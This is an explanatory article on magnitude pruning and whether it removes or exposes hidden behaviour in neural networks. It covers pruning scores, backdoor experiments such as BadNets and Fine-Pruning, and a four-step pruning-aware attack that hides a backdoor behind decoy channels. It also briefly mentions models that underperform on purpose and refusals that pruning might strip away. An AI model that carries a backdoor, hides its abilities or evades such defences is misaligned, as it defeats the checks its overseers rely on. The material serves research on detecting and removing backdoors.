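# Magnitude pruning as a way to remove or expose hidden behaviour in neural networks

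## What are magnitude pruning and hidden behaviour?

Magnitude pruning shrinks a trained neural network by setting its smallest weights to zero. Engineers use it mainly to reduce storage and computation, since suitable hardware and software can skip the zeros. Pruning also changes what the network computes, sometimes slightly and sometimes substantially. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to use this side effect to remove or expose hidden behaviour, meaning behaviour that a network can produce but does not show under ordinary testing. The best-studied case is the backdoor, a response that someone deliberately plants in the network and that a particular feature of the input triggers. Experiments called pruning differ considerably in what they remove and how they rank candidates for removal.

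### Weights, layers and the pruning procedure

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying the inputs by learned numbers called weights. A layer's weights form a grid with one row for each neuron and one column for each input. Each neuron multiplies every input by the weight in the matching column, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a large set of examples come close to the right answers. Many image networks also contain convolutional layers, in which a small block of weights, called a filter, slides across the picture and produces one output channel. Large language models consist mostly of plain grids, and pruning methods for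 these models usually target them. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) puts the grids' share at around 99% of all parameters.

Pruning starts by giving each weight a score that estimates how much the network would lose without it. In magnitude pruning, the score is the weight's absolute value. The engineer chooses a sparsity (the share of weights to set to zero) and finds the threshold below which that share of the scores lies. A mask holds a 0 for each weight whose score is below the threshold and a 1 for every other weight. Multiplying each weight by its mask entry gives the pruned layer. The engineer can then retrain the network so that the remaining weights adjust to the removal, while the mask keeps the removed weights at zero.

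Pruning a layer with two neurons and four inputs to 50% sparsity removes four of its eight weights. Which four are removed depends on which weights are compared with one another.

| Rule | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0.9, −0.05, 0.3, 0.02 | −0.4, 0.1, −0.7, 0.6 |
| Magnitude, one threshold for the layer | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | −0.4, 0, −0.7, 0.6 |
| Magnitude, one threshold per row | 0.9, 0, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0, −0.7, 0.6 |
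| Wanda, one threshold per row | 0.9, −0.05, 0, 0 | 0, 0.1, −0.7, 0 |

The four smallest absolute values in the whole layer are 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. A single threshold removes those four weights and keeps −0.4, leaving the first neuron with one weight and the second with three. A separate threshold for each row removes two weights from each neuron, so it removes −0.4 and keeps 0.3, even though −0.4 has the larger absolute value.

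This choice can greatly affect a language model's performance. Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among (lower is better). The unpruned model scored 5.68. After magnitude pruning to 50%, perplexity was 17.29 with one threshold per layer, 13.41 with one per row and 8.86 with one per column. They saw no similar advantage for thresholds per row on image classifiers, so results from one kind of network may not carry over to the other.

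### Scores that look at the inputs

The last line of the table comes from Wanda, the method that Sun and colleagues proposed. A weight matters to the output only through its product with an input, and inputs can differ widely in size. Wanda therefore multiplies the two:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to neuron i, and ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the norm of input j, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over a set of sample texts. These samples are called the calibration data, and in this case they are 128 passages of general web text. Suppose the four inputs in the example have norms 1, 10, 1 and 1. The first neuron's scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.02, so Wanda keeps the −0.05 that magnitude pruning removed and drops 0.3 instead. For the same reason, it keeps 0.1 in the second neuron and drops 0.6.

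If the inputs are uncorrelated, removing a weight adds exactly its squared score to the squared error of the neuron's output. For the first neuron, removing −0.05 and 0.02 adds about 0.25 to the squared error, and removing 0.3 and 0.02 adds about 0.09. The large norm in the example is modest compared with those in real models. Language models above roughly 6 billion parameters develop a few internal features about 100 times larger than the rest, which is one reason small weights can matter.

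SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, introduced a few months before Wanda, also takes account of how the inputs vary together. Its score is

Sᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, with H = XXᵀ + λI

where X holds the calibration inputs, XXᵀ records how strongly each pair of inputs moves together, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion of the matrix stable. With λ at zero and uncorrelated inputs, the score reduces to the square of Wanda's. SparseGPT then does something that neither magnitude pruning nor Wanda does: it changes the weights that remain. When weight m of a row goes, the others shift by

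δ = −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) · H⁻¹₍:,ₘ₎

where the last factor is column m of the inverse matrix. The idea is easiest to see with two inputs that always carry the same signal. Delete the weight on one, add its value to the weight on the other, and the output stays as it was. To keep the cost manageable, the algorithm works through the columns from left to right, chooses the mask for 128 columns at a time and adjusts only the weights it has not yet passed. Computing the scores for LLaMA-65B took 1,353 seconds with SparseGPT and 5.6 seconds with Wanda.

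SparseGPT's compensating step complicates the study of hidden behaviour, because a change in behaviour could come from the deletions or from the adjustments to the remaining weights. Magnitude pruning and Wanda, when used without retraining, leave the remaining weights unchanged, so any change in behaviour comes from the deletions alone.

### Patterns and schedules

The pruning described so far is unstructured, meaning that it removes individual weights wherever they are. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as neurons, filters, attention heads (the parts of a language model that relate words to one another) or layers. In the example, the absolute weights of the two neurons add up to 1.27 and 1.8. Pruning the neuron with the smaller total would remove the first one, including its weight of 0.9, the largest in the layer. Structured pruning leaves a smaller network that runs faster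 on any machine, but it usually reduces accuracy more than unstructured pruning at the same sparsity, because it removes useful weights along with useless ones.

The 2:4 pattern is a compromise between the two. In every block of four consecutive weights along a row, at least two must be zero. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that recent NVIDIA chips store only the non-zero values and small indices marking their original positions, then use those indices to pick out the matching inputs and skip the other multiplications. Each row of the example is one block of four, so both masks with a threshold per row satisfy the pattern. The mask with a single threshold for the layer does not, since it leaves three weights in the second row. Large matrix multiplications run nearly twice as fast in this format, according to *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021). The gain for a whole model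 is smaller. Sun and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.24 times on LLaMA-7B.

One-shot pruning removes the full target share of weights at once, while iterative pruning removes a little, retrains, and repeats. Removing 20% of the surviving weights per round leaves about 11% of the original weights after ten rounds. Iterative pruning usually reaches higher sparsity because the network can adapt between cuts. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods on AlexNet, an image classifier. Without loss of accuracy, a single round of pruning and retraining shrank the network fivefold, and repeated rounds shrank it ninefold. Without retraining, pruning could remove about half the weights before accuracy suffered.

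### From Optimal Brain Damage to language models

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues proposed Optimal Brain Damage, which scored each weight by the second derivative of the training error, a measure of how sharply the error curves upwards as the weight changes. Its successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also accounted for interactions between weights and adjusted the remaining weights to compensate for each removal. SparseGPT later built on this method. Second derivatives take a lot of computation in large networks, and in 2015 Han and colleagues showed that pruning by magnitude alone, followed by retraining, could reduce AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and VGG-16, a larger classifier, from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy. For *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained small image classifiers, removed the smallest weights, reset the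 remaining ones to their values before training, and trained again. The sparse networks, often 10–20% of the original size or less, matched the full ones, but did worse when they were given new random starting values. Frankle and Carbin hypothesised that a dense network contains a small subnetwork whose starting values already suit it to learning the task alone. Repeated retraining became impractical for most users once language models had billions of parameters, and in 2023 SparseGPT and Wanda introduced ways to prune them in one pass without retraining.

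### How much pruning language models tolerate

Plain magnitude pruning worked badly in that setting. Frantar and Alistarh found that OPT-175B, an early open model with 175 billion parameters, kept its quality only up to about 10% sparsity under magnitude pruning, but up to 50–60% under SparseGPT. At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning raised the model's perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000, while SparseGPT lowered it to 8.21.

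Pruning damages more recent models less, though not uniformly. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) pruned five chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters without retraining them, then averaged their scores (in %) over five tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and arithmetic.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% | Magnitude, 50% | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% |
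|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 68.2 | 24.6 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 67.3 | 66.4 | 22.5 | 44.8 | 46.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 70.3 | 70.9 | 56.6 | 62.3 | 61.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2 | 57.7 | 42.6 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 63.3 | 57.0 | 40.7 | 51.5 | 49.7 |

Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity ruined Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, while Wanda left Qwen2.5-7B with four fifths of its score and Llama3.1-8B with two thirds. After magnitude pruning, Qwen2.5-7B still got 51.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but it solved none of the programming or arithmetic problems. With Wanda, it solved 37.8% of the programming problems and 63.3% of the arithmetic problems. Gemma2-9B held up fairly well under 50% magnitude pruning, so the method isn't useless on all language models. The 2:4 pattern is also 50% sparse but does more damage, and it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score to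 37.6 even with Wanda.

Larger models usually lose less accuracy. On Sun and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-65B fell only from 67.0% to 66.7% after Wanda removed half its weights. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency when it removed whole units from the newer Qwen3 family. At 50%, average accuracy fell from 72.1% to 66.5% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 65.4% to 47.6% in the 4-billion-parameter one. Under plain magnitude pruning, however, a larger model can be less accurate than a smaller one. In *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B had an accuracy of 63.0% after magnitude pruning to 50%, while Qwen2.5-72B had 41.3%.

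Pruning can damage some abilities more than an average score shows. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) used one language model to guide the pruning of another, Qwen3-8B, to about 43% sparsity. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell from 77.4% to 56.7%, and its score on a test of factual recall halved, from 50.6% to 25.2%. At higher sparsities, the damage depends heavily on the pruning method and on what is done afterwards. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) combined second-derivative scores with gradual pruning and beat earlier methods at 70% to 99% sparsity on LLaMA-2 and Qwen3 models. Small models pruned without these techniques break down well below 99% sparsity. In *Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B had perplexities between 76 and 148 on three text datasets at 70% sparsity, and between about 2,300 and 28,000 at 90%, before any further training to recover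 the loss.

If a hidden behaviour disappears from a 7-billion-parameter model after 50% magnitude pruning, most of the model's other abilities may have disappeared too.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built what is now a textbook example of a backdoor. They used a system that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto copies of stop-sign pictures, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and mixed them into the training data. The yellow square is the trigger, the input feature that sets off the backdoor. The network learned the backdoor from this training data, without any change to its design.

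The network's clean accuracy, its accuracy on inputs without a trigger, was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the attack. Its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears, was 90.3%, meaning it labelled about nine in ten stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The attack also worked outside the dataset, on a real stop sign near the researchers' office. When they stuck a Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

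A buyer who tests such a network on ordinary photographs is unlikely to notice the backdoor. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but accuracy on warning signs rose, so the average changed little. Later training on clean data does not necessarily remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, it reached 74.9% accuracy on clean pictures but only 61.6% on pictures with the trigger.

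Any test of pruning as a way to remove a backdoor needs to measure both the attack success rate and accuracy on clean inputs, because setting every weight to zero would remove the backdoor but make the network useless. The attack success rate also needs to be compared with that of a network trained without a backdoor, since a sticker can cause errors there too. In the same study, the accuracy of the detector without a backdoor fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the yellow square was present. Pruning should therefore aim to reduce the error on triggered inputs to that ordinary level, not to zero.

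### Behaviour that training has suppressed

Hidden behaviour can arise without an attacker. During its initial training on text, a language model learns things its developer would rather it did not pass on, such as instructions for making a weapon. Later training teaches it to refuse requests for them, but the knowledge may well remain in the weights. A model can also have a skill that it does not display because part of its training rewarded it for performing below its ability.

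Unlike a backdoor, suppressed capabilities and responses can exist without anyone having planted them, and there may be no single trigger that brings them out. Researchers therefore measure how often the model complies with requests it used to refuse, or how well it does on a test it used to fail, rather than an attack success rate with and without a trigger. The desired outcome also depends on the purpose. A developer about to release a model wants its refusals to survive pruning, while an evaluator who wants to know what the model could do if someone removed the refusals might be glad to see them fail first.

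### Two hopes

One hope is that pruning can delete hidden behaviour without the defender needing to know the trigger, or even whether there is one. Ordinary inputs presumably make little use of the weights that serve a backdoor, so a score based on ordinary use should rank those weights low. Gu and colleagues found some support for this in a backdoored sign detector, where groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was in the picture. Wanda's score does depend on use, and calibration text without the trigger would give low norms to inputs that only the trigger excites. Magnitude pruning scores weights by size alone, so it would delete a backdoor and spare the rest only if the weights that carry the backdoor also happened to be small.

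The other hope is that pruning exposes hidden behaviour, which requires the hidden behaviour to survive more pruning than whatever conceals it. If refusals depend on smaller weights than the knowledge they cover, moderate pruning could remove the refusals and leave the knowledge accessible. Repeated rounds of pruning might similarly reveal a backdoor if they destroyed the network's ordinary skill but left its response to the trigger intact. Deleting the same backdoor using the same ranking of weights would require the opposite order, with the response to the trigger failing before the ordinary skill.

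## What does a network lose when its small weights are removed?

Whether magnitude pruning removes or exposes a hidden behaviour depends on how early it removes the weights behind that behaviour. The method assumes that small weights contribute little, but the effect of removing a weight also depends on how sensitive the network's error is to it, and this sensitivity can differ enormously between weights.

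### The cost of removing one weight

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, derived the cost by treating the training error E as a smooth function of the weights. If each weight uᵢ changes by a small amount δuᵢ, the error changes by

δE = Σᵢ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error as weight i changes, hᵢᵢ is the curvature (how quickly that slope itself changes), and hᵢⱼ records how weights i and j interact. Three simplifications shorten the formula. A fully trained network sits at a minimum of the error, where every slope is zero, so the first sum vanishes. Ignoring interactions removes the third sum, and treating the error as exactly quadratic removes the higher-order terms. Setting a weight to zero means changing it by −uᵢ, so the estimated cost is half the curvature times the weight squared:

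sᵢ = ½ hᵢᵢ uᵢ²

Removing a weight of 0.05 with curvature 400 raises the loss by an estimated ½ × 400 × 0.05² = 0.5, while removing a weight of 0.5 with curvature 1 raises it by 0.125. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight first, even though this raises the loss four times as much. Ranking weights by size is certain to agree with ranking them by their effect on the loss only if every weight has the same curvature, because the effect then depends on size alone. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) gives the same condition and adds that interactions between weights must be weak.

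Le Cun and colleagues compared the rankings on a network that recognised handwritten digits from postal codes and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights in order of the estimated rise in error did much less damage than deleting them in order of magnitude. Magnitude was still a better guide than random deletion, which raised the error too much to fit on the same chart. The estimates matched the actual rise in error for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that they became less accurate because they ignored interactions between weights, and because the quadratic approximation worked less well for the larger weights then being deleted.

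Interactions between weights matter especially when many small weights work together. Suppose a neuron receives the same signal through 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.02 and curvature h. Estimating the increase in error from removing each weight separately and adding the results gives 100 × ½h × 0.02² = 0.02h. Removing all 100 together removes a combined weight of 2 and raises the error by ½h × 2² = 2h, a hundred times as much. Magnitude pruning could therefore destroy a behaviour spread over many small weights, even if no single weight matters much. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, criticises ignoring interactions and states that magnitude pruning often eliminates the wrong weights, because "small weights can be necessary for low error".

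### The same weight on different data

Curvature also depends on the examples used to measure it. For a weight that carries input xⱼ to neuron i, Le Cun and colleagues showed that

curvature = cᵢ · xⱼ², averaged over the examples

where cᵢ is the curvature of the error with respect to the neuron's weighted sum. Because the input is squared, an input 100 times larger than its neighbours, like the outlying features in large language models, raises the curvature 10,000-fold if all else is equal.

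Suppose a weight of 0.3 multiplies the activation of a neuron, which is 0 on clean inputs and 5 when a trigger is present, and let cᵢ be 2. On clean examples the curvature is 2 × 0² = 0, so the estimated increase in loss from removing the weight is also 0. On triggered examples the curvature is 2 × 5² = 50, and the estimated increase is ½ × 50 × 0.3² = 2.25. If one example in a hundred is triggered, the estimate for the whole sample is 0.0225. Magnitude pruning ranks the weight by its size, 0.3, whichever examples are in the sample.

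In a real backdoor, the neuron may also respond to some ordinary inputs, in which case the clean curvature is no longer zero. The formula is also less reliable on clean data because it leaves out the slope term. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) explains that this term drops out only if training is assumed to have converged. A backdoored network is trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, so even if it converges, the slopes on the clean examples alone need not be zero, and removing a weight might even lower the error on them.

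### Small weights and small changes

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network on a smaller dataset, changes the network's existing weights. If it moves a weight from 0.80 to 0.83, magnitude pruning keeps the change because it ranks weights by their total size, and 0.83 is large. If it moves another weight from 0.01 to 0.02, pruning probably deletes both the change and the original 0.01. Deleting only the change would require a copy of the original network, so that its weights could be subtracted from the fine-tuned ones.

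Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, measured how much further training changed the weights of models built on Llama 2 and similar networks. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, usually moved a weight by less than 0.002. Continued pre-training on large amounts of new text could move weights by around 0.03. Some fine-tuning falls between the two, and *DARE the Extreme* (2024) reports an average change of 0.017 in a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on two large mathematics datasets.

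Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020) found in *Compressing BERT* that the weights in each layer of BERT, an early language model, follow a bell curve around zero, with standard deviations of about 0.03 to 0.05. In a layer with a standard deviation of 0.04, pruning to 50% removes every weight with a magnitude below about 0.027. A change of 0.002 can move a weight across that threshold only if its magnitude is already within 0.002 of it, which is true of about 6% of the weights.

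Gordon and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks and found that this changed the set of weights selected by magnitude pruning by less than 6%. On average, a weight's position in the size ranking shifted by 0–4% of the ranking's length, and the largest weights shifted least. *Movement Pruning* (2020) reports the same stability, concludes that the weights magnitude pruning will remove can be predicted with high confidence before fine-tuning starts, and proposes scoring weights by whether training is pushing them away from zero instead. A magnitude mask for a fine-tuned model therefore mostly reflects the model's original training. If someone planted a behaviour by fine-tuning, the mask removes the parts of it that lie in weights that were already small.

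Losing those parts may not be enough to remove the behaviour, because the weight changes made by fine-tuning are highly redundant. Yu and colleagues deleted some of these changes at random and scaled up the rest. Models generally kept their new skills with 90% of the changes deleted, and the 70-billion-parameter WizardMath did so with 99% deleted. Without the scaling, results became noticeably worse once 30–40% of the changes were deleted. Deleting the smallest changes first usually did more harm than deleting at random, which suggests that the small changes matter in combination.

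Deleting whole weights was far more destructive. When Yu and colleagues removed a random 10% of the weights of WizardMath-13B and rescaled the others, its score on school arithmetic problems fell from 64.2% to 0.4%. They report similar collapses under magnitude pruning, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Egashira and colleagues, whose five chat models lost at most about 6 points when 20% of their weights were removed.

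### Where reinforcement learning makes its changes

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy, changes far fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of weights effectively unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The weights that reinforcement learning did change were spread over nearly all layers.

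In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more careful test on newer models and found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same under reinforcement learning. Rounding explains part of this. The models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with wider gaps between larger numbers. A change of 0.001 is lost to rounding near 0.8, where the gaps are about 0.004, but is recorded near 0.01, where they are about 0.00006. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate to make the changes bigger, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged did change.

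They also found that reinforcement learning altered the smallest weights more often than chance would predict and tended to leave "principal" weights unchanged. Principal weights are those whose positions hold the largest values in a simplified copy of the weight grid that keeps only its strongest patterns. Supervised fine-tuning, by their account, mainly changes these principal weights. When they let reinforcement learning alter only small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, training closely followed the unrestricted run.

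This is the best evidence that one kind of training changes small weights in particular. However, some of the excess must come from rounding, because a change big enough to alter a small weight can be rounded away in a large one. Zhu and colleagues also did not prune the trained models to see which skills disappeared.

### Harder tasks suffer first

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argued that small weights hold knowledge that difficult tasks need. To test this, they removed the individual weights with the smallest magnitudes in one step and varied task difficulty in six ways. They gave the 2019 language model RoBERTa more or less data for fine-tuning. For the chat model Vicuna-7B, they varied the number of answer options on MMLU, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the length of the passage containing the answer. They also compared multiple-choice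 questions with questions that required the model to produce a fact. Finally, they ranked the difficulty of three tests by how far the larger Vicuna-13B trailed human performance.

On the easier versions of the tasks, about 10–15% of the weights could be removed with little loss of accuracy. With five worked examples in the prompt, Vicuna-7B lost no accuracy on MMLU until 14% of its weights had been removed, but it lost accuracy earlier with no examples. The losses grew as more weights were removed and as the tasks got harder. Wanda and SparseGPT, which don't rank weights by magnitude alone, produced the same pattern and helped more on easy tasks than on hard ones.

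Yin and colleagues then tested whether the values of the small weights mattered, or only the freedom to adjust them. They froze RoBERTa's smallest weights at their original values during fine-tuning. Freezing 90% of all weights did no harm on three easier tasks, and freezing up to 70% did no discernible harm on three harder ones. Setting small weights to zero and letting fine-tuning train them again gave worse results than keeping them. The original values evidently held something that the model could not relearn from the fine-tuning data.

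Part of the link between task difficulty and lost accuracy may come from how Yin and colleagues measured the loss. They divided each fall in accuracy by the unpruned model's accuracy, and guessing gives 50% with two answer options but 25% with four. If pruning wiped out a model's knowledge completely, a score of 70% on the two-option version would fall by two sevenths, and a score of 50% on the four-option version would fall by half. Replacing each weight grid with a simpler approximation, which doesn't select weights by size, also caused steadily growing losses, although rounding the weights to fewer bits did not. Hard tasks may therefore be fragile under several kinds of damage, not only the removal of small weights.

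Gordon and colleagues compared magnitude pruning with random deletion in BERT. They pruned by magnitude within each weight matrix, then continued the original training on Wikipedia and books. The unpruned model averaged 87.2% on five tasks. It averaged 86.2% without the smallest half of its weights and 78.8% without a random half, so small weights mattered much less than average ones. Removing the smallest 30% left the average at 87.1%, so longer training on broader data may repair damage that fine-tuning on one task cannot.

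Magnitude pruning reduced accuracy more on some tasks than on others. As sparsity rose from 40% to 70%, BERT's accuracy at spotting duplicate questions fell from 90.1% to 88.6%, while its accuracy at judging whether sentences were grammatical fell from 78.4% to 72.7%. The newer Qwen2.5-7B lost its ability to do arithmetic but kept much of its MMLU score, although guessing could account for part of the score that remained.

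### The images that pruned classifiers get wrong

An average can also hide losses within a single task. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 classifiers at each of several sparsities on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed the individual weights with the smallest magnitudes gradually during training, so the networks could adapt. They counted the classes whose accuracy shifted significantly relative to the overall average, and the test images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks' most common answer.

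| Networks | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Unpruned, weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

At 70% sparsity, accuracy had fallen by less than two points, but more than a third of the classes had shifted by a statistically significant amount. The results at 30% sparsity are much weaker evidence. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 would appear affected by chance, and rounding the weights to 16 bits changed the answer on more images than 30% pruning did. The original network probably scored two classes almost equally on those images.

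The images affected by pruning were hard even for unpruned networks, which got 39.8% of them right. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were affected. The participants judged that 43.6% of the affected images required a choice between closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. They found several objects in 59.2% of the affected images and 39.5% of the others, and judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20.1% of the affected images and 8.9% of the others. Pruning also made the networks more sensitive to poor picture quality. At 90% sparsity, their accuracy relative to the unpruned networks fell by 40% on pictures with one kind of artificial noise, but by only 8% on pictures with altered brightness.

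Among photographs of faces, those affected by pruning disproportionately showed uncommon attributes, and Hooker and colleagues concluded that networks use much of their spare capacity for rare cases. Pruning may not remove backdoors early, even though triggered inputs are also rare. A trigger such as the yellow square in Gu and colleagues' experiment is a simple feature that always leads to the same answer, while the images that pruned classifiers got wrong were often ambiguous or mislabelled. Hooker and colleagues also pruned during training, which would give a network repeated chances to relearn a backdoor if the poisoned examples stayed in the data.

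### Does hidden behaviour live in small weights?

This claim has little support as a general rule, because it would require the weights behind hidden behaviour to be systematically smaller than those behind ordinary skills, and nothing in the training process ensures that. A backdoor lowers the error on poisoned examples just as any other learned pattern lowers the error on its own examples. The weight it needs depends on the strength of the input signal. Adding 3 to a neuron's sum takes a weight of 0.3 if the input is 10, but a weight of 6 if the input is 0.5. Researchers have to measure whether the filters that carry a particular backdoor are small or large, and a loss of refusals after pruning would not by itself show that small weights held them.

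Studies of pruned networks support the claim that removing small weights together lowers accuracy on difficult or unusual inputs more than it lowers average accuracy. This makes it harder to use pruning to expose a hidden ability. If the ability involves a difficult task, such as writing working code for an attack, pruning may destroy it before removing whatever hides it.

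## Did pruning remove the first backdoors it was tested on?

Pruning removed or weakened all three backdoors when the attacker had not planned for it. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) deleted filters from three backdoored networks. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector. They then built backdoors that survived pruning, and found that fine-tuning the pruned networks weakened those too. This was not magnitude pruning, because they ranked filters by average activation on clean inputs, not by the size of their weights.

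### The spare-capacity idea

Liu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside company, the attacker, to train a network. The company controls the training and can even set weights by hand, but it must return a network of the agreed design and never sees the clean validation data that the customer keeps for testing.

Liu and colleagues began their case for pruning with the fact that a backdoored network still does its ordinary job well. They reasoned that a network that can learn a second behaviour without getting worse at the first must have spare capacity, and that the backdoor may use neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues had already seen such neurons in their sign detector. Liu and colleagues also found them in the face and speech networks, where some channels of the last convolutional layer were almost inactive on clean inputs but active when the trigger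 was present.

| System | Trigger | Intended error | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (DeepID, 1,283 people) | A particular pair of sunglasses | Identify the wearer as one chosen person | 97.8% | 100% |
| Speech (AlexNet, spoken digits) | A noise pattern | Report the next digit up | 99% | 77% |
| Traffic signs (Faster R-CNN, three types of sign) | A Post-it note | Report any wrong type | 85% | 99.2% |

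Liu and colleagues planted all three backdoors by poisoning the training data. For the faces, they superimposed the sunglasses on pictures of 180 people and relabelled the pictures as the target. For speech, they added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones. For the signs, they added a poisoned copy of every training image with a random wrong label. Any wrong answer counted as a success in the sign attack, so they defined its success rate as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean ones. A rate of 99.2% means the detector got fewer than one in a hundred triggered signs right.

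### Removing the quietest channels

The defender runs the network on clean validation data and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes channels one at a time, starting with the lowest average, measures accuracy after each removal, and stops when it falls below a chosen limit. Liu and colleagues pruned only this layer because later layers represent features more sparsely, so removing a channel there changes the network's behaviour more.

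This ranking can differ completely from one based on weight magnitude. Suppose a filter has large weights that match the pattern of a sticker. On pictures without the sticker, its weighted sum is negative, and the ReLU function that follows replaces negative numbers with zero. The filter's average activation on clean data is therefore zero, so the defender removes it early. A ranking by total weight would keep it until near the end. Wanda also uses sample inputs, but it scores individual weights, while this method scores a whole filter by its output.

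Liu and colleagues saw roughly three phases as they pruned. They first removed channels that responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changed nothing. They then removed channels that responded to the trigger but hardly at all to clean inputs, and the attack success rate dropped while clean accuracy held. Finally, they removed channels that ordinary inputs needed, and clean accuracy fell. A ranking based only on clean data can place the trigger's channels after the idle ones only if the trigger's channels respond at least faintly to clean inputs, so "dormant" must sometimes mean nearly inactive rather than completely inactive.

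The attack success rate fell sharply once the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels, depending on the network, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. A real defender could not see the attack success rate fall, because measuring it requires the trigger. Liu and colleagues therefore kept pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%, hoping to pass the point where the backdoor failed. This rule produced the falls in attack success to 0%, 13% and 35%.

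The 35% success rate for traffic signs is still well above the rate of ordinary errors. By the same formula, the yellow square had a success rate of only about 9% on Gu and colleagues' detector without a backdoor. The two detectors were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the sign backdoor survived.

### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues next asked whether an attacker could put the clean and malicious behaviour on the same neurons. Their pruning-aware attack does this in four steps:

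1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Remove the channels that are dormant on clean inputs, as the defender would.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data. If it can't learn both behaviours, put a channel back and try again.
4. Put the remaining removed channels back, so that the network has the agreed design, and lower their biases (the constants added to their weighted sums) so that they stay silent.

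The restored channels are decoys. The defender removes them first because they have the lowest activations on clean inputs, but the backdoor was trained without them and does not depend on them. They also look normal because they keep their weights from clean training. In the attacked face network, about 84% of the last convolutional layer's channels were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs. Only about 3% of the channels were active in the sign network, and about 15% in the speech network.

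Pruning failed against all three networks. In the face recogniser, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% by the time the attack success rate dropped. In the speech recogniser, pruning until the attack success rate fell to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. In the sign detector, clean accuracy fell while the attack success rate stayed high. Protecting the backdoors against pruning weakened the attacks only slightly. Before pruning, the sign attack's success rate was 90% instead of 99%, and the other two were practically unchanged.

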